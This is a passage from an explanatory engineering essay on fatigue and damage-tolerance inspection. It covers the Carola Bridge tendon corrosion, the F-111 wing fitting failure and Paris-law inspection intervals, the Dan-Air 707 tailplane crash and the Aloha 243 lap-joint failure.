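The bridge opened in 1971 with three parallel concrete decks, A and B for road traffic and C for trams. Concrete is weak in tension, so the builders threaded bundles of steel wire, called tendons, through ducts in the concrete, pulled them tight, and filled the ducts with mortar. The tendons squeeze the concrete and keep it from cracking under load. Each tendon had 24 wires, and deck C had roughly 180 to 190 tendons at the pier where it failed.

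MKP's *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), the expert report for the city, found a single cause, hydrogen-induced stress-corrosion cracking. When acidic moisture corrodes a high-strength steel, the reaction can release hydrogen, which enters the metal and makes it crack under tension. The wires, which came from a steelworks at Hennigsdorf, near Berlin, were of a type especially prone to this cracking.

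The damage began before the bridge opened. *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, a paper by Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues from the investigation, explains that the tendons in the deck slab had to be left partly tightened, in ducts without mortar, while workers built the span they would support. East German rules allowed this for ten days without special protection. The builders blew cold air through the ducts every day before tightening and saw no rust, but the investigators think that water later condensed at the ducts' high points. Earlier laboratory tests had shown that even brief dampness could start cracks in this steel.

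The alkaline mortar stopped the corrosion once workers pumped it in, but the cracks remained, and trams and temperature changes made them grow by fatigue. A few broken wires had mortar on their fracture surfaces, so they must have snapped before workers finished filling the ducts, more than fifty years before the collapse. At the failed section, more than two-thirds of the tendons in the deck slab had at most 20% of their steel intact.

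A beam that joined the three decks near the middle of the river had probably kept deck C standing. As C's tendons failed, the beam passed more of C's load to deck B. Then, after two hot weeks, the temperature dropped suddenly overnight. The top of the bridge shrank while the river kept the underside warm, and the free end of C's long arm rose slightly. This moved load from the beam back to the damaged tendons. Scheerer and colleagues think that passing trams then broke more wires, the arm put load back on the beam, and the beam's support tore off. Deck C could not hold itself up without the beam.

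The Silver Bridge had no second path for the load. The Carola Bridge had one, which probably delayed its collapse for years, but nobody was checking it. The second path also reduced the sagging and cracking that might have revealed the damage.

### What inspectors could see in Dresden

By the late 1990s engineers had found that Hennigsdorf steel wire was susceptible to stress corrosion, and in 2011 the federal transport ministry put it on the list of endangered types. German guidance did not require owners to replace bridges built with it. Owners were asked to show by calculation that, if wires broke unnoticed, the concrete would crack visibly before the bridge failed. The Carola Bridge passed this check in 1996.

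Inspectors recorded cracks across the deck in 2000. The two plausible causes were broken wires and creep, the slow deformation of concrete under steady load. Engineers chose creep because the bridge was known to be creeping, and one hinge had sagged by about 30 cm by 1993. The cracks were also narrower than 0.2 mm, and everyone expected failing tendons to cause much wider ones. The city then measured the cracks' movement, ran load tests and, from 2004, monitored the gap at the hinge. TÜV Nord's *Bridges under scrutiny* reports that the last main inspection, in 2023, found a need for repairs but no immediate danger.

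The cracks could not have given the expected warning. MKP's interim findings, *Vorläufige Erkenntnisse zur Ursache und Hergang des Teileinsturzes der Carolabrücke* (2024), concluded that even just before the break the cracks would have stayed within the limits that the design code allows. The section over the pier held so much steel that losing a few wires barely stretched it. Bridgeweb adds that the most likely place for cracks was under the tram tracks. The city had followed the rules, and MKP found no negligence. But the rules treated small cracks as reassuring, even though this bridge would show only small cracks before it broke.

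The investigators also magnetised the tendons through the concrete and measured the field at the surface, where a broken wire shows up as a pair of magnetic poles. On decks A and B, with the asphalt stripped off, this method could find damage once at least 20% of the wires at one cross-section had broken, though not always, because the breaks were scattered along the length. Workers opened three suspect spots and found broken wires at two, including a tendon with nine of its 24 wires broken. They also found broken wires in places where the method had shown nothing.

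The Carola Bridge is therefore a less extreme case than the Silver Bridge. The damage in deck C went far beyond 20% before the deck fell, so an unusual and expensive survey might have found some of it. A routine inspection could not have found any, and even the special survey would have missed cracks that had not yet become breaks.

### What happened to bridges with the same steel

*Carolabrücke in Dresden* (Marx, 2025), the lead investigator's presentation to the press, reported cracks in every tendon examined in deck C and in tendons of decks A and B as well. MKP had already ruled out reopening the two road decks, even temporarily, because they might fail without warning. Engineers considered a test load, but Galvanotechnik's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* reports that they judged it too dangerous with steel this brittle. Instead, they fitted acoustic sensors to detect snapping wires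 and required at least four weeks of monitoring before ships could pass underneath. The sensors record new breaks but cannot show how many wires had already broken. The city decided to demolish both decks, and by May 2025 officials were rewriting the national rules for assessing stress corrosion.

Saxony also began intensive checks on 19 other structures that contain the same steel and belong to its road authority's portfolio, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. One of them, the 1977 Elbe bridge at Bad Schandau, closed on 7 November 2024 after a special inspection found cracks near its tendons. The authority did load-test this bridge, in April 2025, after taking material samples and setting up close monitoring.

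The bridge later returned to service. *B 172, Brückenprüfung an der Elbebrücke Bad Schandau* (2026), a notice from the road authority, the Landesamt für Straßenbau und Verkehr, announced a routine inspection for May 2026 with one direction open to traffic. Like the Comet's pressure tests, the load test showed only that the bridge was strong enough on that day. The engineers still have to judge how fast the remaining cracks are growing in wires they mostly cannot see.

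## The F-111 and the calculation of an inspection interval

Engineers first applied damage tolerance on a large scale to the F-111, an American fighter-bomber whose wings swing back for high-speed flight. In December 1969 one lost a wing after about 100 flight hours, although the design had passed a fatigue test of 16,000 simulated hours. The US Air Force responded by replacing its safe-life approach with damage tolerance.

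### A flaw from the factory

The wings of an F-111 turn on two pivots, and the fittings around the pivots carry the wings' whole load. To keep the fittings light, General Dynamics made them from D6AC steel, heat-treated to a tensile strength of at least 1,520 MPa, about twice that of the Silver Bridge's eyebars.

On 22 December 1969, aircraft number 94 was pulling up from a practice attack at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada when its left pivot fitting broke. The wing came off and both crew members died. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) gives the aircraft's flight time as 105 hours and the load as 4 g, four times its load in level flight. The design limit was 7.33 g.

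Investigators found a dark crescent on the broken surface, with a narrow, lighter band along its edge. The crescent was a flaw from manufacture, and the band was a fatigue crack that had grown from it in 105 hours. Tiffany and colleagues call the flaw a forging lap, a fold that closes during forging without the metal joining. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) reports that metallurgists thought it was a crack that opened as the forging cooled. *Historical Rationale for Design Restrictions on D6AC Steel in U.S. Aerospace Structures* (Flores-Lamb and Motes, 2019) quotes an Air Force history that describes it as a one-inch (25 mm) surface crack.

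The load at failure gives a rough idea of how dangerous the flaw was. K rises in proportion to stress and to the square root of crack length, so a crack that breaks a part at 4 g is about (7.33/4)², or 3.4, times as long as one that would break it at 7.33 g. Since the crack had grown very little in service, aircraft 94 probably left the factory unable to carry its limit load, and flew for 105 hours because no pilot had yet maneuvered hard enough to break the part.

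The manufacturer had inspected the fitting with three methods, and Lincoln explains why each missed the crack. The fitting was so large and awkwardly shaped that the magnetic field was too weak to draw iron particles to the crack. Ultrasonic inspection could not detect the crack because of its angle to the surface. The crack was also too tight and wrongly oriented to show on X-ray. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* adds that a reinforcing rib stood close to the crack.

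### Why the fatigue test had not covered it

The Air Force had adopted safe life in 1958, after two B-47 bombers broke up from fatigue in separate accidents on the same day. It required manufacturers to test an airframe to four times its design life. The factor of four, called the scatter factor, allowed for variation in fatigue life.

The F-111's fatigue test began in August 1968. The steel box that joins the two wing pivots failed three times, at a bolt hole, a bracket hole and a bulkhead, and General Dynamics changed the design each time. A new box then lasted 16,000 simulated hours. The Air Force accepted this result as proof of a 6,000-hour life with a scatter factor of four, because the test loads were harsher than those it expected in service.

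A scatter factor of four was too low for this steel, even in parts without a serious flaw. Engineers often describe scatter with the Weibull distribution. In its simplest form, the share of parts that fail by time t is about (t/T)^k, where T is a typical life and k is larger when lives vary less. Lincoln gives k as 4 to 6 for aluminium structures and 2 to 3 for high-strength steel. About one part in 4,000 would fail within a quarter of the typical life if k = 6, compared with about one in 64 if k = 3. Lincoln estimates that steel with k = 3 may need a factor of 13.

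Ordinary scatter still does not explain the failure of aircraft 94. If the typical life was 16,000 hours and k was 3, the chance that a given aircraft would fail by 105 hours was about one in 3.5 million. More likely, its fitting had a kind of flaw that the test article didn't have. A fatigue test can reveal a weak point that every aircraft shares, such as the bolt hole that failed in 1968, but not a flaw that only a few aircraft have, unless one of them happens to be the test article.

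Other aircraft types had failed in the same way. The table gives figures from Tiffany and colleagues for the F-111, the F-5 fighter, the KC-135 tanker and the C-133 transport.

| Aircraft | Hours in fatigue test | Hours at failure in service | Where the crack started |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-111 | 40,000 in the end | 105 | Forging flaw in the wing pivot fitting |
| F-5 | 16,000 | 1,900 | Tool mark in the lower wing skin |
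| KC-135 | 55,000 | 1,800 in the earliest of 28 cases | Badly made fastener holes in the wing |
| C-133 | 38,000 | 12,200 | Flaw made while shaping the fuselage skin for a rivet |

None of the 28 KC-135 cases destroyed an aircraft, because the rest of the wing carried the load. An Air Force study of 12 fleets in the late 1960s found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at material or manufacturing defects.

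These other failures influenced the Air Force's decision. The laboratory could not reproduce the F-111 fracture, and no other F-111 had failed that way in flight. Lincoln thinks that if aircraft 94 had been the only case, the Air Force would probably have treated it as an isolated case and kept the safe-life approach.

### Cold proof-loading

The Air Force grounded the F-111 fleet and then had to find out which other aircraft had dangerous flaws. The usual inspection methods had missed a 25 mm crack, so an aircraft that passed them again could still have had one. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a proof test, which means loading the structure to see whether it breaks.

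Charles Tiffany, a member of the board's panel and later the lead author of the 2010 report, had used the idea on rockets. According to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, he and a colleague named Masters proposed in 1965 that an ordinary strength test could also serve as a crack inspection. Engineers first used this method on rocket motor cases and tanks, after a series of failed launches at Cape Canaveral.

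The F-111 test worked as follows:

1. Engineers cooled the aircraft to −40°C. Cold makes this steel less tough, so a smaller crack is enough to break it.
2. They bent the wings to the design limits, 7.33 g upwards and 2.4 g downwards.
3. If a part contained a crack longer than the critical size at −40°C, it broke on the ground.
4. If nothing broke, any remaining crack had to be shorter than that. Engineers then calculated how many flight hours it would need to reach the larger critical size at normal temperatures.

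If the cold reduces toughness by 30%, the critical crack in the test is 0.7², or 49%, of its size at normal temperature, because critical size varies with the square of toughness. Any crack in an aircraft that passes must therefore at least double in length before it becomes critical at normal temperature, and the aircraft has at least the time that takes. The Comet's pressure tests had also set an upper limit on the size of any crack, but nobody then knew how long a crack of that size would take to become critical.

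By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 aircraft. Tiffany and colleagues report that it repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours and later, with better estimates of crack growth, every 3,000 hours, though AFGROW gives an interval of 1,000 hours. By 2000 there had been 11 major failures during proof tests. Lincoln says that without the tests, each of these aircraft would have failed in flight before reaching the life the fatigue test had appeared to guarantee. After each failure, the Air Force inspected the rest of the fleet and modified aircraft where necessary, as it would have done after a crash.

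Proof testing has drawbacks. It breaks flawed parts, and it has to load every place where a crack might matter. According to AFGROW, it works best on brittle materials such as high-strength steel, and the Air Force has generally used it on major airframe parts only as a last resort. The load can also do harm. Watters, in *Strain Surveys of Fuel Flow Vent Hole Number 13*, measured strains in an F-111 wing under simulated proof loading and found extensive yielding at two places where fatigue cracks had appeared in service. Metal that yields in compression is left in tension when the load is removed, which helps to open a crack, whereas metal that yields in tension is left in compression, as it was at the corners of the Comet's windows.

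### The rules of the 1970s

The Scientific Advisory Board recommended damage tolerance for all future aircraft. The Air Force included it in a standard in September 1972 and issued detailed requirements, MIL-A-83444, in July 1974. It also reassessed its existing aircraft, which took more than a million hours of work. Civil regulators adopted the approach a few years later.

The new rules required engineers to start by assuming a corner crack of 0.05 inch (1.27 mm) at a fastener hole and a surface flaw 0.125 inch (3.2 mm) deep elsewhere. The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits* (2011) explains that nobody could model every burr, scratch, weld defect and impurity that a factory might leave. Engineers instead use a crack of standard size to represent them all, and assume it has the most harmful location and orientation.

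The assumed flaw, a 0.05-inch (1.27 mm) corner crack, is larger than most real ones, since defects in ordinary fastener holes measure about 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) at most. But it is smaller than the worst flaws and would not have represented the one in aircraft 94. Tiffany and colleagues therefore call it a gross oversimplification to describe the Air Force's method as calculating how long a 0.05-inch crack takes to grow to failure and dividing by two. The proof test determined the starting size on the F-111, and engineers had to assume much larger flaws for some titanium castings in the later F-22 fighter.

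The inspection times come from two calculations, which the U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerance Inspection Methodology for Slow Crack Growth Metallic Structure* (2012) sets out:

- The first inspection takes place at half the time that the assumed flaw needs to grow to its critical size.
- Later inspections take place at intervals of half the time that a crack needs to grow from the detectable size to the critical size.

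A clean inspection shows only that any crack is probably too small for that method to find. Engineers therefore assume that a crack just below the detectable size remains after every inspection, and they calculate the repeat interval from that size. Such a crack is usually larger than the flaw they assume in a new part, so the repeat interval is usually shorter than the time to the first inspection.

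Dividing by two gives inspectors two chances to find a crack before it becomes critical. If a crack becomes detectable the day after an inspection, the next inspection comes halfway through its remaining growth and another comes just before it becomes critical. If it becomes detectable later in the interval, both inspections come earlier in its growth. Lincoln states that the detectable size is one that inspectors find 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. If misses were independent, both inspections would miss the crack about once in a hundred times.

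The same factor also covers errors in the calculation. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* explains that a structure must last longer than the planned interval because crack growth is uncertain. If inspectors visually check a particular spot every year, the structure must survive two years with the damage. If they walk around the aircraft every ten flights, the structure must survive 50 flights, a factor of five.

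Some parts are impossible to inspect, or would break from a crack too small to find. For these, the assumed flaw must take at least two design lifetimes to grow to critical size. An accessible part whose flaw grows that slowly may need no inspections either, because the inspection interval is half the growth time, which is at least a full design lifetime. The Air Force's 2012 bulletin describes a design that needs no inspections as the ideal, but says most aircraft fall short of it because tests reveal unexpected weak points, crews fly the aircraft harder than planned, or the service keeps it longer.

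The rules also allowed fail-safe structures, but these still need inspections. Lincoln says the crash of an F-4 fighter in January 1973 convinced the Air Force that a second load path is useful only if someone finds the first break before the second path fails. For parts inspected at a depot, AFGROW's *Fail Safe Crack Arrest Structures* sets the interval at half the remaining life of the neighbouring structure once the first member has broken.

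### The Paris law

To calculate any of these intervals, engineers need to know how far a crack grows on each flight. The usual formula is the Paris law, which Gautam, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *SIFBench*, a database of K values, write as

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the crack's half-length and N is the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K during the cycle. C and m are constants that engineers obtain by growing cracks in specimens of the metal and measuring their growth.

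The law is named after Paul Paris, an American engineer. In the early 1960s, he and several colleagues argued that ΔK controls the rate of fatigue cracking. Engineers already used K to predict when a crack would break a part, and Paris applied it to the slow growth beforehand as well. Cracks with the same ΔK grow at about the same rate, whatever their length, so engineers could measure growth in a small specimen and apply the result to a wing.

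The law is a fit to measurements and doesn't follow from any deeper theory of metals. For many metals m is around 3 or 4. If m is 3, doubling the stress range makes the crack grow eight times as fast. A crack four times as long also grows eight times as fast, because K depends on the square root of length.

### A worked interval

The following example is illustrative. It uses the tough sheet from the first section, whose critical half-length was 39 mm at a limit-load stress of 200 MPa. The constants are round numbers that do not describe any particular aircraft:

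- C = 1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with growth in metres per cycle and K in MPa√m
- m = 3
- a stress range of 100 MPa, once per flight
- a starting half-length of 1.27 mm

For a crack in a wide sheet, ΔK = Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the stress range. At the start, ΔK is 6.3 MPa√m and the crack grows by about 0.025 thousandths of a millimetre per flight. When a reaches 39 mm, ΔK is 35 MPa√m and the crack grows by 4.3 thousandths of a millimetre per flight, 170 times as fast.

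To find the total number of flights, engineers add up the growth from one length to the other. With m = 3 the sum has an exact form:

N = 2/(C × Δσ³ × π^1.5) × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the starting and final half-lengths in metres. With these constants, the first factor is about 3,592. The bracket is 28.06 − 5.06, or 23.00. The crack therefore takes about 82,600 flights to become critical, and the first inspection falls at half of that, about 41,300 flights.

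Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack with a half-length of 5 mm (10 mm from tip to tip). The bracket becomes 14.14 − 5.06, so the crack takes about 32,600 flights to grow from 5 mm to 39 mm. The repeat interval is half of that, about 16,300 flights. The table follows the assumed crack through this schedule.

| Flights | Half-length of the crack | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 mm | The aircraft enters service |
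| 41,300 | 3.6 mm | First inspection; the crack is too short to find reliably |
| 57,600 | 6.9 mm | Second inspection; inspectors should find it |
| 73,900 | 17.8 mm | Third inspection; inspectors have another chance |
| 82,600 | 39 mm | The crack is critical at limit load |

The crack grows by 2.4 mm in the first half of its life and by more than 35 mm in the second. The first inspection would probably miss the assumed crack, but it is done to catch any crack larger than the calculation allowed for and to start the repeat inspections early enough.

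A less sensitive method leaves much less time. If inspectors can find a crack only once its half-length reaches 20 mm, about 7,200 flights remain and the repeat interval is 3,600. On that schedule they would examine the part ten times before the assumed crack was long enough to find, then have two chances to find it in the last 7,200 flights.

The next table repeats the calculation with a stress range 20% higher and the critical size unchanged. This could happen if crews flew more demanding missions without increasing the highest load. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, so every period shrinks by the same factor.

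| Detectable half-length | Flights left at 100 MPa | Repeat interval | Flights left at 120 MPa | Repeat interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 32,600 | 16,300 | 18,900 | 9,400 |
| 10 mm | 17,700 | 8,900 | 10,300 | 5,100 |
| 20 mm | 7,200 | 3,600 | 4,200 | 2,100 |

A higher limit load matters much less. If the everyday stress range stayed at 100 MPa but the limit-load stress rose by 20%, the critical half-length would fall from 39 mm to 27 mm, but the time for a crack to grow from 5 mm to the critical size would fall only from 32,600 to about 29,000 flights. Engineers therefore need to know the everyday loads very accurately to set an interval.

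Halving the starting flaw to 0.64 mm would raise the total growth time from 82,600 to about 124,000 flights, so the first inspection would come about 50% later. Tiffany and colleagues report continuing pressure on the Air Force to relax its assumed flaw sizes, but they argue against doing so because the sizes had worked for three and a half decades.

The factor of two allows for a moderate error. If C were really twice as large, a crack would need only 16,300 flights to grow from 5 mm to 39 mm, and inspections every 16,300 flights would give inspectors one chance to find it instead of two. A stress range 26% above the estimate would have the same effect. The constants in this example also make the crack grow slowly. Cracks about 6 mm long in Comet G-ALYR grew by 0.05 mm per cycle, roughly 200 times as fast as a 6 mm crack in this sheet.

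### Where the Paris law fails

The law works best for cracks a millimetre or more long, under fairly regular loads, in an environment like that of the laboratory tests.

Very short cracks, close in size to the metal's grains, often grow faster than the law predicts from tests on longer cracks. Some grow even when ΔK is too low to make a long crack grow. A calculation that started from a microscopic crack could therefore greatly overestimate the part's life. Assuming a 1.27 mm flaw mostly avoids this problem, because the calculation starts after the short-crack stage.

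Overloads slow a crack's growth because they leave the metal just ahead of its tip in compression. The simple law leaves this out, so it usually overestimates growth when a part meets occasional heavy loads. A test with more heavy loads than the aircraft will meet in service is dangerous to rely on, because cracks will grow faster in service than they did in the test.

The Air Force made this mistake with the KC-135. In a 1962 fatigue test, engineers applied 90% of limit load every 200 flights to mark the crack surfaces so that they could later measure the cracks' growth, according to the National Research Council's *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997). The heavy loads also slowed that growth. A second test in 1972 used only 62% of limit load every 200 flights, and engineers found 1,060 cracks, compared with 367 in the first. Accounts differ on whether the wing also failed sooner. The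 National Research Council gives 43,200 hours for the second test and 55,000 for the first, whereas Lincoln gives about 55,000 for both.

Corrosion is harder to include, because the crack-growth law covers only load cycles and a parked aircraft can corrode without adding any. Tiffany and colleagues consider this a small problem in many aluminium parts, where steady tension in the main load direction has little effect until a crack is nearly critical. But they warn that stress-corrosion cracking can occur in high-strength steels even in mild conditions. Since the 1970s the Air Force has measured crack growth rates in the environment where the part will operate and chosen metals that resist stress corrosion. Even so, the National Research Council reported concern that corrosion had made some of the KC-135's calculated inspection intervals too long.

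### What the calculation needs

An inspection interval from this method is safe only if five conditions hold:

1. **Engineers can measure the defect.** A crack has a length, and K shows how close a crack of that length is to breaking the part under a given load.

2. **The defect grows according to a known law.** Engineers need the right constants and the right loads. Lincoln describes a failure of the T-38, a training version of the F-5, after the Air Force's training command had changed how it flew the aircraft without telling the maintenance engineers. The engineers therefore left the inspection intervals as they were. The Air Force now tracks the use of each aircraft so that it can adjust them.

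3. **Inspectors can detect the defect well before it becomes critical.** In the KC-135's original wing, the detectable crack was almost as long as the critical one. Some cracks became critical while still hidden under the heads of fasteners. Inspectors would have had to check thousands of holes at very short intervals, so the Air Force relied on the wing's fail-safe design and then replaced the lower skins with a tougher alloy. The Silver Bridge was worse, because the critical crack was too small to find without taking the joint apart.

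4. **The structure can carry its load while the defect grows.** Air Force rules require a part to withstand limit load until the crack reaches its critical size. Aircraft 94 probably failed this condition on its first flight, and no schedule of later inspections would have made it safe in the meantime.

5. **Someone inspects the structure and acts on the result.** Tiffany and colleagues list what the planners of the 1970s took for granted. Engineers would identify every critical place and choose a suitable method for it. Trained inspectors would carry out every inspection and find every crack in time, and the depots would have the money and staff for the repairs. The planners thought that inspections could then keep an aircraft safe indefinitely, until the repairs cost too much. Tiffany and colleagues say that engineers no longer believe this, partly because inspectors who search for years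 without finding a crack may become complacent. The Air Force now also sets service-life limits, by which it must modify or replace the structure.

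## Dan-Air 707 and Aloha 243: ageing airliners and the inspection rules that followed

When the US Air Force adopted damage tolerance in the early 1970s, airliner manufacturers still relied mainly on fail-safe design. They had to show that an aircraft would probably survive the failure of any one important structural member, and the rules let them show this by calculation alone. Boeing's 707 met that requirement on paper, but one crashed in Zambia in 1977 after a structural member broke.

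The aircraft, G-BEBP, was a freighter belonging to the British airline Dan-Air. On 14 May it was approaching Lusaka in good weather. About 25 seconds after the crew lowered the flaps to their landing setting, the right half of the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, came off. The aircraft hit the ground five seconds later, killing all six people on board. The British investigator, Wilkinson (1979), blamed metal fatigue combined with an inadequate fail-safe design in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*.

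### The spare chord in the tailplane

In flight the tailplane usually pushes the tail down, which bends the tailplane's tips downwards and puts the top of its main beam, the rear spar, in tension. On the first 707s the spar had two metal strips, called chords, along its top and bottom edges, with a thin plate called the web between them. For the later 300 series Boeing made the tailplane longer and added a third chord halfway down the spar, meant to take over if the top chord broke. Metal at the middle of a bending beam hardly stretches, so the third chord carried almost no load in normal flight and did not wear out. Boeing also fitted the third chord's attachment pin loosely to keep load off the chord.

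Boeing did not fatigue-test the new tailplane, and neither American nor British rules required it to. A test of the older, shorter tailplane had produced a crack only after 240,000 simulated flights. Then flight tests showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced the inner part of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. Steel is stiffer, so the skin took more of the load and passed it into the top chord through the fasteners near the fuselage. Boeing checked that the change had not reduced the tailplane's strength under a single heavy load, but nobody realised that it had shortened the fatigue life.

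The original analysis had also missed the loads on the tailplane when pilots raised the speed brakes after landing. The tailplane then shook about five times a second, with loads of up to 80% of the highest on a typical flight.

The crack started at the eleventh fastener hole in the top chord and grew for about 7,200 of the 707's 16,723 flights before the chord broke completely. Once the crack was about 7 mm long, it grew by roughly 1 mm every 125 flights, apart from a few jumps. In one flight its hidden front moved 21 mm while its visible length barely changed.

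The broken faces of the chord had bruised each other, and new fatigue cracks had started in parts that were under little stress while the chord was whole. Wilkinson estimated that the aircraft probably made up to 100 flights after the chord broke before the tailplane came off. The third chord therefore extended the tailplane's life by little more than 1% of the time the crack had been growing.

### Why the spare chord broke

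Boeing had calculated that if the top chord broke, its load would pass into the third chord and along it to its pin. After the accident, Boeing cut through the top chord of a real tailplane, loaded the tailplane, and found that much of the load instead went round the break and back up through the web into the stump of the top chord beside the fuselage. The stump was still firmly attached and very stiff, while the third chord could give because its pin was loose. The stump's end fitting carried about 30% of the bending load. The upward pull tore the top edge off the third chord, and the crack then turned down through the rest of it.

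The test tailplane broke at a bending load about 35% above the load in a steady approach. Wilkinson estimated that raising the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tailplane, could have increased the load on the Lusaka approach to as much as 25% above the breaking load. With its top chord broken, G-BEBP could therefore have lost its tailplane on an ordinary landing.

Boeing's engineers had considered a break in the top chord, but they assumed the worst place for one was the end fitting, as it had been on the older tailplane. On the new spar, a break slightly further out was worse.

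### Inspections that could find only a broken chord

Boeing recommended an outside visual check of the spar every 1,800 flight hours. It allowed 24 minutes for this and several other items on each half of the tailplane. According to Wilkinson, a crack partway through the chord was practically impossible to see, even with dye penetrant. Inspectors could expect to find it only after the chord had broken and the gap had opened. That would have been enough if the tailplane could fly for a long time with a broken chord, as Boeing believed.

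Since joining Dan-Air, G-BEBP had averaged 3.8 hours per flight, so 1,800 hours was about 480 flights. A check at that interval had at most about a one-in-five chance of falling within the last 100 flights before the accident. The last check was 176 flights before it, when the chord was probably still in one piece.

Dan-Air's schedule also left out the words "rear spar" and drew inspectors' attention to the skin, as did most of the other British schedules that Wilkinson examined. He thought this probably made no difference, because the crack was too hard to see. Inspectors checked the tailplane more thoroughly from inside, but only on a quarter of the fleet at a time, every 14,000 hours, and the front of the spar was hard to reach.

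Under the Air Force's rule of inspecting at half the available time, the interval depended heavily on the inspection method. Inspectors looking for a broken chord would have needed to check every 50 flights, or about every three and a half weeks for G-BEBP. The crack took some 3,500 flights to cross the exposed top of the chord. If inspectors had used a method that could find it as soon as it got there, checks every 1,750 flights, or a little over two years of Dan-Air's flying, would have given them two chances to catch it.

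Wilkinson concluded, as the Air Force had after the F-4 crash of 1973, that a spare member only delays failure unless someone finds the first break in time. After the Dan-Air accident, inspectors found cracks in the same spar on 38 of the 521 aircraft with this type of tailplane, and four of the 38 needed new spar parts.

### The 1978 rule and principal structural elements

The FAA began reviewing its fatigue rules in November 1976, six months before the Lusaka accident. In 1978 it revised 14 CFR 25.571, the fatigue regulation for large aircraft, to require damage tolerance. Manufacturers could still use safe life where damage tolerance was impractical, as it often is for landing gear.

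The rule depends on identifying the right parts. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), its guidance on the regulation, defines a principal structural element as one that carries a significant share of the flight, ground or pressurisation loads and whose integrity is essential to the aircraft's overall structure. Its examples include spar chords, engine mounts, pressure bulkheads and the joints between skin panels.

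Manufacturers must evaluate each of these for damage tolerance, so a part that they wrongly class as minor can miss the evaluation. This problem came up again with UPS Flight 2976 in 2025. Wilkinson had recommended in 1979 that inspection schedules name the members on which a fail-safe design depends and state how important each one is.

The 1978 rule applied only to new designs. The industry used the same methods to draw up supplemental inspection programmes for older types, and the FAA made airlines carry them out from the 1980s. The Boeing 737's programme was due to take effect by November 1985.

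These programmes covered only parts that needed a special inspection to reveal damage. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a review of the accident described below, the 737's programme left out the thin fuselage skin. Boeing expected a crack there to turn at the tear straps, reinforcing strips inside the skin, so that a flap would open and let the air out safely. The damage would then be obvious, so looking for cracks beforehand seemed unnecessary.

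### Aloha 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet (5.5 m) of the cabin roof and upper walls tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui with the remaining 94 people. A passenger later said she had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but had not told the crew.

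The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours. Boeing's projections for the type assumed about 1.5 flights per hour, and at that rate so many flights would take nearly 60,000 hours. In terms of cabin fatigue, it was therefore much older than its hours suggested.

The fuselage had failed along a lap joint, where the edge of one skin panel overlaps the next by about three inches (76 mm). On early 737s Boeing joined the panels with glue and three rows of rivets, and the glue was supposed to carry the load from cabin pressure. It cured at room temperature, so workers had to keep it very cold until just before use, and it sometimes set too early or picked up condensation. Poor surface preparation also weakened some joints, and parts of others never bonded.

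Moisture then got into the gaps in the bonded joint and corroded the metal, which separated more of the joint and let in more moisture. As the bond failed, the rivets took over the load. Each rivet hole had a countersink, a conical recess for the rivet head, that went through the full thickness of the upper skin. This left a knife edge that concentrated the stress, and fatigue cracks started at many neighbouring holes.

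The failed section fell into the sea and searchers did not recover it, so the evidence about where the failure began is indirect. In a letter to Aloha's president, the NTSB (1989) concluded that many small cracks along the S-10L joint had probably linked up quickly into one or more large ones. It based this on damage elsewhere on the aircraft and on others in the fleet, measured crack growth, and the joint's history.

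### Why a calculation for one crack gave the wrong answer

Engineers call this pattern of cracks along one joint multiple-site damage. Once the cracks leave the structure unable to carry the loads the rules require, they call it widespread fatigue damage.

Cracks at neighbouring rivet holes upset the usual calculation, as the sheet in the earlier worked example shows. A single crack 10 mm long from tip to tip had 32,600 flights left before it reached its critical length of 78 mm. If the sheet instead had a row of rivet holes 25 mm apart, with a 10 mm crack through each one, only 15 mm of sound metal would be left between neighbouring cracks. At the limit-load stress of 200 MPa, the average stress in those strips would be 200 × 25/15, or 333 MPa, slightly more than the 325 MPa at which the alloy 2024-T351 yields. If three strips tore, four cracks would become a single crack 85 mm long, which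 is already longer than the critical length.

Each crack on its own seems to have tens of thousands of flights left, but the row of cracks together might not survive one flight at limit load. An inspection interval of 16,300 flights, which was right for the single crack, would be useless for the row.

The cracks in Aloha's aircraft also grew slowly before they joined. In another lap joint, S-4R, NTSB investigators found that five of the largest cracks had each grown by less than 0.5 mm in the aircraft's last 2,624 flights. Tracking a single crack there would have given little cause for alarm.

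Multiple-site damage also kept the tear straps from working. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, puts the design limit on damage at less than two frame spacings, or about 40 inches (1 m). Tests and service experience had seemed to support that limit. But a strap can stop a crack only if the metal beyond it is sound and the strap is still attached. The NTSB believed that other cracks, loose straps or both had prevented the skin from flapping open as designed.

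### How a directive makes an inspection compulsory

Boeing had known about problems with the joint for 18 years. The dates below come from the FAA review.

| Year | What had appeared in service | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Corrosion in lap joints | Boeing issued instructions for sealing the joints, which helped only partly |
| 1972 | More experience of the same joints | Boeing changed the design for new aircraft and issued instructions for corrosion inspections |
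| 1974 | Tear straps coming unbonded | Boeing added inspections for fatigue cracks, although none had yet appeared |
| 1987 | Fatigue cracks at four joints | Boeing raised its instructions to alert status, and the FAA made some of the inspections compulsory |

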